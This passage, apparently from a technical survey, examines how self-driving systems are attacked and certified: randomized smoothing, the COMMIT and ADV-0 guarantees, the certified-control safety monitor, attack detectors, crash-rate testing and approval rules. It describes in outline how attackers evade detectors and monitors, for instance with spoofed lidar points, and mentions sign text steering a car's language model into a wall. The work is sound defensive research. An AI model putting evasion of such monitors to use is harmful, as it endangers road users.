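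Newer attacks have mostly been tried only on small or experimental vehicles. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a patch that lets an attacker steer an end-to-end driving system. In tests on a physical platform, with the patch shown on a phone screen, the vehicle completed the attacker's whole sequence in both settings. The attacker wants to redirect the vehicle, which need not involve a crash, so a test that counted only collisions could miss a successful attack.

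### Attacks, accidents and pranks

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as experiments. The results show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has used such an attack maliciously on a public road.

Song and colleagues cite one incident from ordinary traffic. In a 2020 video, another driver's manoeuvre makes a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road, and the Tesla's driver has to intervene. Song and colleagues say the manoeuvre could count as aggressive or inconsiderate but doesn't look intentionally malicious. The incident is evidence that ordinary driving can trigger this kind of failure, but not evidence of an attack. Pranks, such as stepping in front of a driverless taxi to make it stop, are different because they abuse a safety feature that works as intended.

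Malicious cases would also be hard to identify. Text on a screen can disappear before anyone investigates, and the manoeuvres that ACERO finds obey the traffic rules, so a crash report might record only a software error or careless driving. Even if a complete search of police and accident records found no attacks, some could still have happened.

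## Guarantees for driving systems and what they assume

A certificate, unlike a clean accident record, covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they lie within its perturbation set. Its value depends on the size of that set and on the proof's other assumptions.

### Randomized smoothing

The certificates for driving discussed here rely on randomized smoothing, a method that Yang and colleagues take from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. It turns an ordinary image classifier into one with a provable guarantee:

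1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. Return the most common answer.

Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image moves the centre of the noise. If δ is small compared with σ, most of the noisy copies could have come from either the original or the attacked image, so the shares can't change much. In the worst case they become

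$$p_A'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad p_B'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can change only once these two shares meet, which happens at the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The proof uses nothing about the classifier's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size.

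As a hypothetical example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the classifier answers "stop sign" for 99 per cent of the noisy copies and "speed limit" for the other 1 per cent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.58. An attack of size 0.25 could lower the share of "stop sign" answers to no lower than 91 per cent, and an attack of size 0.58 could make the two answers equally common.

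Now suppose someone puts a sticker on the sign. It covers 20 × 20 pixels in the image and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5. These 1,200 changes have a total ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √1200, or about 17, which is 30 times the certified radius. The certificate is still true, but it doesn't cover the sticker. Within the radius, an attacker could change all 1,200 values by only about 0.017 each, or roughly four steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

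More noise would enlarge the radius, but if the shares of answers stayed the same, σ would have to be about 7.4 to cover the sticker, which would hide the picture completely. A more consistent classifier wouldn't help much, because developers can only estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gave the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, the radius at σ = 0.25 would be only about 0.95, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. For a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, with 1,000 noisy copies of each, the network would have to run 20,000 times a second.

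### From the camera to the steering

A guarantee that a label won't change is of little use for predicting how a car will drive, because only some wrong labels could cause a crash. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to the steering.

In their system, a network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera image. Each class corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness, a measure of how much sideways force the tyres produce when they slip slightly. On asphalt, the range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian in sunny weather, 60,000 to 80,000 in light rain and 20,000 to 40,000 in snow. The controller uses this range to calculate a maximum safe speed and the steering needed to keep the car in the centre of its lane. An attacker who makes a snowy road look sunny can get the car to drive too fast.

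Mistaking rain for snow only makes the car slower, so Yang and colleagues give each label a safe set, which contains the label itself and every label for a more slippery road. In the formula for the radius, $p_B$ becomes the share of the most common answer outside the safe set. In an invented example, 70 per cent of the noisy copies in light rain get the label "light rain", 25 per cent "heavy rain" and 5 per cent "sunny". With σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing compares 70 with 25 per cent and gives a radius of 0.15. The new version excludes "heavy rain" because it is in the safe set, compares 70 with 5 per cent and gives a radius of 0.27.

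The proof for the whole system has a gap here. It assumes that the predicted stiffness range contains the true stiffness, which holds if the label stays correct. But the safe set for light rain includes snow, and the stiffness range for snow doesn't overlap the range for light rain. The car would probably still be safe, since it would drive more slowly, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on images from the CARLA simulator and from two collections of real driving. The certified radii ranged from 0.55 with σ = 0.25 to 2.26 with σ = 1. On the CARLA images, an attack cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to zero and raised a measure of unstable steering from 0 to 200. Smoothing reduced it to 6.36. An attack inside the certified radius shouldn't have caused any instability, so at least some of these attacks probably lay outside it,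 and the certificate doesn't guarantee the improvement. More noise gave larger certified radii but less stable steering under attack, with instability at 25 for σ = 1.

A second version of the system predicts the stiffness as a number and returns the median over the noisy copies. If σ and the size of the attack are both 0.25, the median for the attacked image must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates for the original image. The controller allows for every value in that range, widened if necessary to cover the network's ordinary error. Without smoothing, the attack raised instability to 200 on all three sets of test images. Smoothing brought it back to zero with almost no loss of speed.

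The theorem for this version holds for attacks of any size, so in a sense it covers the sticker. But for an attack of size 17, the range between the percentiles widens to include practically every value the network could produce. The controller would have to choose a speed that is safe for all of them, as if the camera had provided no information about the road. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that large attacks degrade performance and that the vehicle may have to stop.

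The theorem also requires computing the range from the original image, which a car under attack doesn't have. The same inequality works in reverse, so the car could instead compute the range from the attacked image and widen it on both sides by the largest error the network makes without an attack. This would still require knowing how large that error can be on any road.

"Robust" also has a fairly weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the car's position and steering stay within some fixed distance of their ideal values, but that distance may be too large to keep the car in its lane. A manufacturer would need to know the actual distance for its own vehicle.

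### Turning or moving the car in front

An ℓ2 limit on pixel changes poorly describes what happens in traffic. If the car in front turns by ten degrees, thousands of pixel values may change by large amounts. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Chu and colleagues therefore limit the car's movement rather than the pixel changes.

They certify systems that detect the car in front by combining a camera with lidar. The attacker may rotate that car by any angle within a limit, or place it at any distance within a limit. Both sensors then receive data that match its new position. For rotation, the proof works roughly as follows:

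1. Choose a grid of closely spaced angles and produce the camera image and lidar points for each.
2. At each angle, add noise to the image and the lidar points, using a separate noise level for each, and record the system's confidence that it has detected a car.
3. Calculate how much the image and the lidar points can differ between neighbouring angles.
4. Use smoothing to cover the angles in between.

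The smoothed system reports its median confidence over the noisy copies. For every angle within the limit, this median is at least as high as the lowest value found anywhere on the grid for a certain lower percentile, $\underline q$:

$$\underline q=\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right)$$

Here $M_x$ and $M_p$ are the largest differences from step 3 for the image and the lidar points, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ are the two noise levels. In an invented example, $M_x$ is 0.6 times $\sigma_x$ and $M_p$ is 0.8 times $\sigma_p$, so the square root is 1 and the percentile is about the 16th. If at least 84 per cent of the noisy copies at every grid angle give a confidence of 0.8 or more, the system will detect the car with at least that confidence at every angle in between. If both differences were twice as large, about 98 per cent of the copies would have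 to reach 0.8.

Step 3 assumes that the data vary smoothly, so that within a small enough interval between angles, no angle produces a larger change than the two ends do. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption empirically but didn't prove it. A windscreen that reflects the sun into the camera at only one angle might violate it.

Huang and colleagues certified detection with at least 80 per cent confidence in all 62 scenes from CARLA, with rotations of up to 30 degrees (the paper prints "30%"). In 33 of the scenes, they also certified the accuracy of the system's box around the car. They report a 53.23-point improvement over single-sensor systems for these boxes. This equals the fusion system's whole score, so the single-sensor system in that comparison apparently had no certified boxes. But the abstract gives the largest improvement as 48.39 points, so the exact advantage is unclear.

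A box counts as accurate if its overlap with the true box is at least half the volume that the two boxes fill together. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size could be 1.5 metres too far forward or back and still count. An error of that size matters little when following another car at 60 metres but a lot when pulling up behind one in a queue.

Producing such a certificate requires camera and lidar data for the same scene at every angle on the grid, which in practice means using a simulator. The guarantee therefore covers only scenes prepared in advance, not the cars a driving system encounters on the road.

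### What each certificate leaves out

| Guarantee | What the attacker may do | What the proof shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, in the worked example | Change the image by up to 0.58 in ℓ2 norm | The label stays the same | The sticker, and how the car responds to the label |
| Yang and colleagues | Change the image by up to 0.55 to 2.26 in ℓ2 norm, depending on the noise and the images | Steering stays within some distance of the ideal | Obstacles, other traffic and false data from other sensors |
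| Huang and colleagues | Rotate or move the car in front within a limit | The system detects the car and, in some scenes, places it fairly accurately | Stickers, false laser returns and the braking that should follow |

A developer could try to fill these gaps by certifying several kinds of change at once. Huang and colleagues' method allows this, but the computation required grows quickly. A grid of 100 angles and 100 distances has 10,000 points, compared with 100 for the angles alone, and adding 100 levels of brightness makes a million. The differences between neighbouring points also add up across the three settings, so each setting needs smaller steps than it would on its own.

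For pixel noise, Croce and Hein's geometric argument can cover several norms at once with less computation, at least for a linear classifier. Both methods can cover only combinations of changes that somebody has listed.

A guarantee for a whole drive is also harder to give when the policy learns by trial and error. Yang and colleagues can give one because a conventional controller, with its own proof of stability, does the steering. Without such a controller, a proof has to account for how the effects of an attack carry from one decision to the next. One could treat all the images in a drive as a single long input, but the certified radius would then have to cover their total change. Over 100 images, a radius of 0.58 would cover a change of only 0.058 per image if the attacker changed them all equally.

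### A bound for hostile traffic

None of these certificates covers other drivers' behaviour. ADV-0, the method that trains a policy against an evolving generator of hostile paths, comes with a theorem about how the policy will perform in real traffic. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, it reads

$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ \ge\ J(\pi,P_\psi)-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_\psi\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\big]}$$

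*J* is the expected total reward of the policy π, so higher is better. $P_{\text{real}}$ is real traffic, and $P_\psi$ is the hostile traffic produced by the generator $G_\psi$. $G_\psi$ started as $G_{\text{ref}}$, a model of ordinary traffic also called the traffic prior. The KL divergence measures how much $G_\psi$ differs from $G_{\text{ref}}$ and is zero if they are identical. The discount γ gives less weight to later rewards, and $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the total reward.

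Under the theorem, a policy's reward in real traffic is at least its reward against the hostile cars, minus a penalty that grows as the generator departs from ordinary traffic. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99, $V_{\max}$ = 50 and a divergence of 0.01, the penalty is about 700. ADV-0's policies earned an average reward of 44.6 against its attacks, so the theorem would guarantee them at least −655 in real traffic, which is far below the score of about −10 for a car that crashed immediately.

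The bound is even weaker with the paper's own constants. The paper uses γ = 0.99 and defines $V_{\max}$ as the largest reward in a single step divided by 1 − γ. Reaching the destination earns 10 points in one step, so $V_{\max}$ must be at least 1,000, and the penalty is at least 14,000 if the divergence is 0.01. The divergence may be larger. A table on training stability lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 without defining it, and if this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 73,000. To bring the penalty below 45, the divergence would have to be less than about one ten-millionth, and a generator that close to ordinary traffic would hardly be adversarial.

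The paper's "worst-case safety certificate" bounds the expected number of safety violations in the same way. With at most one violation per step and a divergence of 0.01, its penalty is about 1,400 violations. The recorded scenes last nine seconds, or about 90 steps, so each can contain at most about 90 violations, far fewer than the bound permits.

Some of this looseness comes from the method of proof, which adds up the possible loss over every time step. But ADV-0 chooses the hostile car's path only once per scene, so whole scenes can be compared directly. This gives a penalty no larger than the range of possible total rewards times the square root of half the divergence. (This simple calculation is not from the paper.) If total rewards ranged over 100 points and the divergence were 0.01, the penalty would be at most about 7 points. The true divergence is probably higher, because ADV-0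 also selects harmful paths from 32 candidates in each scene, which moves the training traffic further from ordinary traffic. Even so, a better proof might give a useful bound.

It wouldn't extend the guarantee to new attacks, though, because of an assumption in the appendix. The formula has no term for how much real traffic differs from the model of ordinary traffic. The proof substitutes one for the other, on the grounds that the model was trained on a large collection of recordings and is a "high-fidelity approximation" of real traffic. Without this substitution, the bound would need a second penalty. If the model gave the wrong probabilities for 1 per cent of traffic, that penalty would be another 99 points, even with $V_{\max}$ at only 50.

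In its appendix, ADV-0 calls the assumption strong but necessary and describes the cases the theorem should cover as "rare but plausible events, rather than out-of-domain anomalies". That description includes a careless driver cutting in, but not false radar distances, weakened brakes, or a driver whose behavior is impossible under the model. ADV-0's simulations, in which training reduced crashes under several generators, are much better evidence for the method than its theorem.

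### Evidence that an action is safe

A guarantee can also come from checking the car's actions, without starting from a list of attacks. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, proposes adding a small, separate program called a monitor that checks every action before the car carries it out. The main driving system must supply evidence that the action is safe, and the monitor blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate, whether the cause is a sticker, a software error or an attack that nobody has thought of.

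Engineers have long used monitors in other vehicles. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the 747, which keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. This works if control is the most error-prone part of the system. In a self-driving car, perception is usually harder than control, and a backup controller given a wrong list of obstacles may make the same mistake as the main one.

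Chow and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that conventional monitors can't do all of this. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may brake too late. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and giving way, can prevent more collisions, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

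Checking evidence is often much easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. The solution uses this difference by letting the main system find the evidence with any algorithm, including a neural network, while the monitor only has to check it.

To continue straight ahead, for example, the main system sends the monitor a selection of lidar points. Each point marks where a laser pulse hit something, so the line from the sensor to that point must have been clear. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, span the whole lane and leave no large gaps. The lidar unit signs its data cryptographically, so the main system can leave points out but can't forge them.

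Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, dropping confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The main system filtered out the confetti, and the remaining points were dense enough for the monitor to let the car continue. The researchers then changed the filter so that it also discarded a real obstacle, plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, and the monitor blocked the action. The monitor has no rules about snow or branches. It contains 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that selects the points.

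The size of the permitted gap determines which obstacles the monitor can miss. At the setting described in the paper, the monitor can rule out an obstacle 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, it can therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap would require more lidar points and a longer check.

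For lane keeping, the main system sends the monitor the camera image and two curves that mark the edges of the lane. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then looks for matching lines in the image. Another version adds lidar points to check that the lines lie on the ground.

On recorded drives with openpilot, the lane monitor caught several wrong estimates, though openpilot corrected each of them on its own within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected lanes when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. On the model car, extra strips of tape caused a simple lane detector to report false lanes, which the monitor rejected every time.

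In another test, Chow and colleagues raised one strip of tape on a platform to imitate a case in which a Tesla apparently mistook a reflection on a concrete barrier for a lane line. The false lane looked plausible in the camera image, but the lidar points showed that one line wasn't on the ground. This is encouraging evidence that the checks can work, but the tests were small. Chow and colleagues also don't report how many wrong lanes the monitor missed on the recorded drives. The lane check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they consider too slow for a production car.

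### What the monitor has to trust

The monitor's guarantee holds only if the sensors, the brakes, the steering and the low-level software that operates them work correctly. In the lane test with lidar, it also depends on the program that locates the ground.

A cryptographic signature proves that a reading came from the sensor, but not that the sensor measured the road correctly. If an attacker shines laser light into the lidar, the sensor will sign the false points along with the real ones. False points close to the car would make it stop unnecessarily, which is also risky. False points further away would be more dangerous, because they could fill the gap left by a real obstacle. An attack on the car's controls could also defeat the check. If someone has weakened the brakes, the car will need a longer distance to stop than the one the monitor uses.

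Some evidence is real but misleading. Two false lines painted on the road, parallel and 12 feet apart, would pass all the lane tests. Chow and colleagues consider the lane check inherently less trustworthy than the obstacle check because lane lines are a social convention, not physical obstacles. In a lidar scan, a paper bag can leave the same gap in the points as a rock, and a thin horizontal bar, such as the arm of a parking barrier, can fall between two rows.

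The lidar points also show only that the lane is clear now, and a hostile driver can cut in a moment later. Chow and colleagues suggest that the monitor could apply the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as well, for example to avoid traffic crossing at a junction. But those rules are guaranteed to prevent accidents only if every road user meets their responsibilities, which a driver trying to cause a crash will not do.

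Certified control therefore doesn't remove the circular problem of certification, but it requires engineers to list the conditions under which the evidence shows that an action is safe, instead of listing the attacks. For the obstacle check, most of those conditions concern a few sensors and the physics of light and braking, which engineers understand far better than the inside of a large neural network. If text on a sign caused a car's language model to steer toward a wall, the monitor would block the action even if nobody had heard of such an attack, provided that the lidar measured the wall correctly.

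The design also requires a driving system that can justify its actions. Chow and colleagues contrast such a system with a single network that connects the sensors directly to the controls. Some end-to-end systems keep an internal map and could perhaps supply lane lines from it. If a network produces only a steering angle, it can't supply lane lines, although a separate program might select lidar points for it.

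### Attack detectors

Like a monitor, an attack detector runs alongside the driving system. But it lets the car continue unless there are signs of an attack, whereas the monitor stops the car unless there is evidence of safety. The detector will therefore miss an unfamiliar attack that leaves none of the signs it checks for.

A detector trained on examples of attacks is weak against new ones. Other detectors don't need such examples because they look for anything abnormal. Chow and colleagues mention one system that warns when the car leaves the range of situations covered in earlier tests. Another, called a reasonableness monitor, rejects perception results that make no sense, such as a mailbox crossing the street. Jiao and colleagues' defence against road patches responds when the camera network's confidence drops.

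An attacker who knows what the detector looks for can try to avoid triggering it, for example by faking a pedestrian crossing the street, which is a reasonable thing for a pedestrian to do. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which attackers adapted to existing defences for camera and lidar systems and defeated them.

Developers can't simply make the detector more sensitive, because unusual scenes are often harmless. A detector that checks ten images a second and gives a false alarm for one in a thousand will produce 36 false alarms an hour. The monitor in certified control has a similar problem where lane markings are faded. Chow and colleagues suggest letting it combine evidence over several moments, so that one bad image doesn't stop the car. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but it would also let the car continue briefly on poor evidence, and at 70 miles per hour a car travels about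 16 metres in half a second.

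## Testing and approval when the attack is not on the list

The certificates and monitors described so far are research prototypes. An authority approving a vehicle relies mainly on tests and on documents about how the manufacturer works. The simplest test is to drive the vehicle a long way and count the crashes.

### What miles without a crash can show

Suppose a vehicle drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, and each mile carries the same small, independent chance *p* of one. The chance of completing all *n* miles safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

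$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that an automated vehicle would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the American average, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the vehicle's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, if it were as safe as a human driver. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, cite Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that clearly demonstrating safety takes hundreds of millions of miles,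 and in some cases hundreds of billions.

For ordinary driving, the shorter of these distances is becoming feasible to cover. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025. If each drove an assumed 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about eight months. But several companies run these cars with different policies, and a software update can change a policy while the miles are being counted.

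Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety under attack, because the rule of three assumes that future miles resemble the test miles. A certain road marking might always make a policy swerve into oncoming traffic, but appear by chance only once in 10 billion miles. A test of 275 million miles would have a 97 per cent chance of never meeting it, and the policy's crash rate in ordinary traffic would indeed be low. But someone who painted the marking on a busy road could make every passing car that uses the policy swerve. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, point out that adversaries act strategically rather than by chance, so a harmful disturbance is no longer a rare corner case once somebody has discovered it.

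### Searching for rare crashes

A tester can also search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Norden and colleagues did this to estimate how often openpilot would crash on a simulated highway with five other cars. Their program varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour, with probabilities chosen to represent ordinary traffic. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below a tenth of a second.

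With purely random simulations, the number needed to estimate a failure rate *p* with a relative error of about ε is

$$N\approx\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with an error of 10 per cent would take about a million simulations. The search reduces this number by splitting the rare event into several more common ones. It runs a batch of simulations, discards those safer than a threshold, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one run in ten passes the threshold at each of four stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

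Openpilot failed in roughly one of every 10,000 simulated runs. Each run lasted ten seconds at about 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. The full method needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling to reach the same precision. Real cars might avoid some of these crashes, because most cars with openpilot have a radar and the simulated one did not.

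Many failures happened in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one, the sun blinded the camera and the network's estimate of the position of the car ahead became very uncertain, as it should have. The planner handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the other car. Testing the network and the planner separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search can correct for an unrealistic model of traffic. Their search space also contained no altered signs, false sensor signals or weakened brakes. Because the method ranks failures by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, a bizarre manoeuvre that causes a crash comes near the bottom of the list. This order is sensible for preventing accidents, but an attacker who can perform the manoeuvre may choose it however rarely other drivers do it.

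### Measuring how hard an attack is to find

Molina-Markham and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation argue that a fixed set of tests can't show which of two defences is better, because an attacker will look for new weaknesses in whichever one the car has. They built a tool called PARAPET that searches for weaknesses as an attacker would and estimates how many attempts it would take to defeat each defence.

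The example is a stop sign altered with ShapeShifter, a published attack that puts a pattern on the sign to make an object detector misread it. The search varies the strength of the pattern, the height of the sign and its tilt in three directions. One defence never alerts the driver. The other compares the outputs of two object detectors with the car's GPS position and a map of stop signs, and alerts the driver if the combination suggests an attack.

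For some of the altered signs, the two defences got similar scores. A tester who used only those signs would have concluded that the first defence was useless. The search then tried 150 more signs, choosing each based on earlier results, and found none that defeated the first defence. Each simulation took about an hour, and the experiments took more than ten days.

This suggests that an attacker using the same method would have to work fairly hard. But the rule of three doesn't apply to the 150 failed attempts, because the search didn't choose them at random, and another search might succeed much sooner. The five numbers also can't describe a projected sign, a false lidar return or a hostile car, and the search couldn't alter the map or GPS signal the defence relies on.

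Molina-Markham and colleagues also printed three of the altered signs and drove a real vehicle towards them in a car park. Ranked by score, the signs were in the same order as in the simulator. This is encouraging, but three signs would match that order by chance one time in six.

### The same crash rate from different crashes

A crash rate may also not show how a policy fails. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present E², a search that starts from a model of ordinary traffic, selects a few cars that could create a conflict with the ego vehicle, and adjusts their paths to cause a crash. They tested three planners. One follows lanes by fixed rules, one mainly controls its distance from the car ahead, and the third, BITS, is partly learned.

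| Planner | Runs with a crash | Front impact | Side impact | Rear impact | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane rules | 51.43% | 11.43% | 42.86% | 28.57% | 2.11 m/s |
| Distance control | 51.43% | 25.71% | 24.71% | 25.71% | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS | 25.71% | 17.14% | 20.00% | 17.14% | 19.70 m/s |

(The impact types add up to more than the total, so some runs apparently count under more than one type.)

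The first two planners have the same crash rate, but side impacts are much more common with the planner that follows lane rules. Guo and colleagues think the attacking cars exploit its rigid lane-keeping by cutting in. BITS crashes half as often as either planner, but at about nine times the impact speed. A buyer who compared only crash rates would consider the first two planners equally safe and BITS safer than both.

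The evidence for a difference between the first two planners is rather thin. All but one of the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/35, so each planner probably had about 35 runs. If so, one planner had side impacts in 15 runs and the other in about 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in impact speed is much larger, but it also comes from few crashes.

E² also shows that results depend on the choice of test scenes. After the lane-following planner trained on crashes that the search had found, its failure rate on the scenes used for tuning fell by 100 per cent at the milder attack strength and by 43 per cent at the stronger one. On separate scenes it fell by only 30 to 37.5 per cent. The separate scenes came from the same generator and contained only conflicts between vehicles, so they test new situations but not a new kind of attack, and E² can't find a weakness to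 a pedestrian, a sticker or a false radar reading.

### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

Some of the crashes these searches find may be unavoidable, which was also a problem in the comparisons of SAGE and ADV-0. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a way to separate these from avoidable crashes. Their method, CARS, replays each crash with the hostile car's path unchanged but a reference driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes it to the policy under test.

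The reference standard comes from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. Under the main version, the policy could have avoided 88.7 per cent of the crashes that CARS generated. The figure is 79.7 per cent under a Japanese version and 97.1 per cent under the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Only 2.2 per cent of the crashes were unavoidable under all three.

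Xiao and colleagues applied the same check to other generators and found a far lower share of avoidable crashes: 44.8 per cent for SafeSim, 21.1 per cent for a rule-based method inspired by CAT, and 7.3 per cent for STRIVE. If these figures are typical, about 7 in every 100 crashes from STRIVE would be failures by the policy, compared with about 89 in every 100 from CARS.

The reference driver can only brake. On roundabouts, where a driver might also steer out of the way, the share of CARS's crashes counted as avoidable fell to 57.5 per cent, but steering might have prevented some of the rest. The replay also keeps the hostile car on its original path, whereas a hostile driver would react if the ego vehicle braked. CARS uses one hostile car at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists. In principle, CARS could also be used to judge crashes caused by false sensor data, but there is no agreement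 yet on what a careful driver should do when the instruments are wrong.

### Hiding whole kinds of attack from the developer

None of these searches measures whether protection carries over to a new kind of attack. A tester could measure this by keeping whole kinds of attack secret from the developers. For the car-following policy, these could be the false radar readings suggested earlier, or weakened brakes. Hiding only the particular radar errors would be a weaker test, because the developers could still train on radar errors in general.

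After the developers hand over a finished policy, the tester trains adversaries against it, as Kuutti and colleagues did with new lead cars. The tester also reports how much computing time each attack used, since a longer search might have found more crashes.

Each kind of unfamiliar attack needs its own result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy crashes in 3 per cent of episodes against new strategies by the lead car, 8 per cent against a new generator of hostile traffic, 15 per cent with weakened brakes and 60 per cent with false radar readings. The average is 21.5 per cent, which matches none of the four rates, and the tester could lower it by adding more tests with lead cars.

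Networks that recognise traffic signs can be much more robust to some image changes than to others. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested two networks that recognised 99.0 and 97.4 per cent of ordinary signs correctly. For both, at least 93.9 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct under random noise, rotation and changes of brightness. Under small ℓ∞ changes, about half of the less accurate network's answers stayed correct, and almost none of the more accurate network's did. Combined changes usually reduced robustness more than single changes. For example, one score was 94.7 per cent for shifting the image, 93.0 per cent for rescaling it and 85.5 per cent for both together.

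An approval authority could keep its attacks secret, unlike those in ImageNet-UA, which are public. But a manufacturer that fails the test will want to know why, and the explanation would reveal the attack. The authority would therefore need a supply of new kinds of attack and a limit on how often a manufacturer can retake the test.

The earlier objection still applies, since somebody has already thought of every hidden kind of attack. But the test is meant only to estimate how far protection extends beyond the attacks the developers prepared for. There is little reason to expect a policy's protection to survive an attack nobody has imagined if it disappears as soon as the channel changes, but some reason for optimism if it survives several unrelated channels.

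Testing a policy on a few hidden kinds of attack gives only an imprecise estimate of how it will handle future kinds. Even if future kinds were random draws from the same pool as the hidden ones, a policy that withstood all eight hidden kinds in a test could still fail against up to 31 per cent of future kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. (For so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*.) To bring this below 5 per cent, the policy would have to withstand 59 hidden kinds. That many would be hard to find, since the published record described earlier added only six attacks in seven years. The assumption of random draws is also generous, because testers don't choose attacks at random.

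Testers could partly answer the objection by storing a policy as it was in 2026 and testing it in 2029 against attacks published in between. Nobody who hardened the policy could have prepared for those particular attacks. The results would arrive too late for the original approval, but they would show how long a manufacturer's protection tends to last.

### What the rules require

Approval rules mostly deal with unknown attacks by regulating how manufacturers work. *UN Regulation No. 155*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. The regulation's requirements map closely to the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. ISO 21448 covers driving functions that work as designed but are still unsafe, for instance because sunlight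 blinds a camera. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, and a UN forum voted for worldwide rules in June 2026.

| Rule or standard | A result against listed attacks | A process for finding new ones | Monitoring after release |
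|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Sample tests of the manufacturer's protective measures | Yes | Yes, with a response to new threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No set result | Yes, through threat analysis | Yes, including handling of new weaknesses |
| ISO 21448 | No, it excludes cyberattacks | Yes, for hazards other than attacks | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No set result | Yes, as part of the safety case | Yes, through safety indicators |
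| EU rules of 2022 | Tests of driving, with no set score for attacks | Yes, through a safety management system | Yes, with reports to the authorities |
| UN rules of 2026 | Tests of driving, with no set score for attacks | Yes, through an audited safety management system | Yes, with reports to the authorities |

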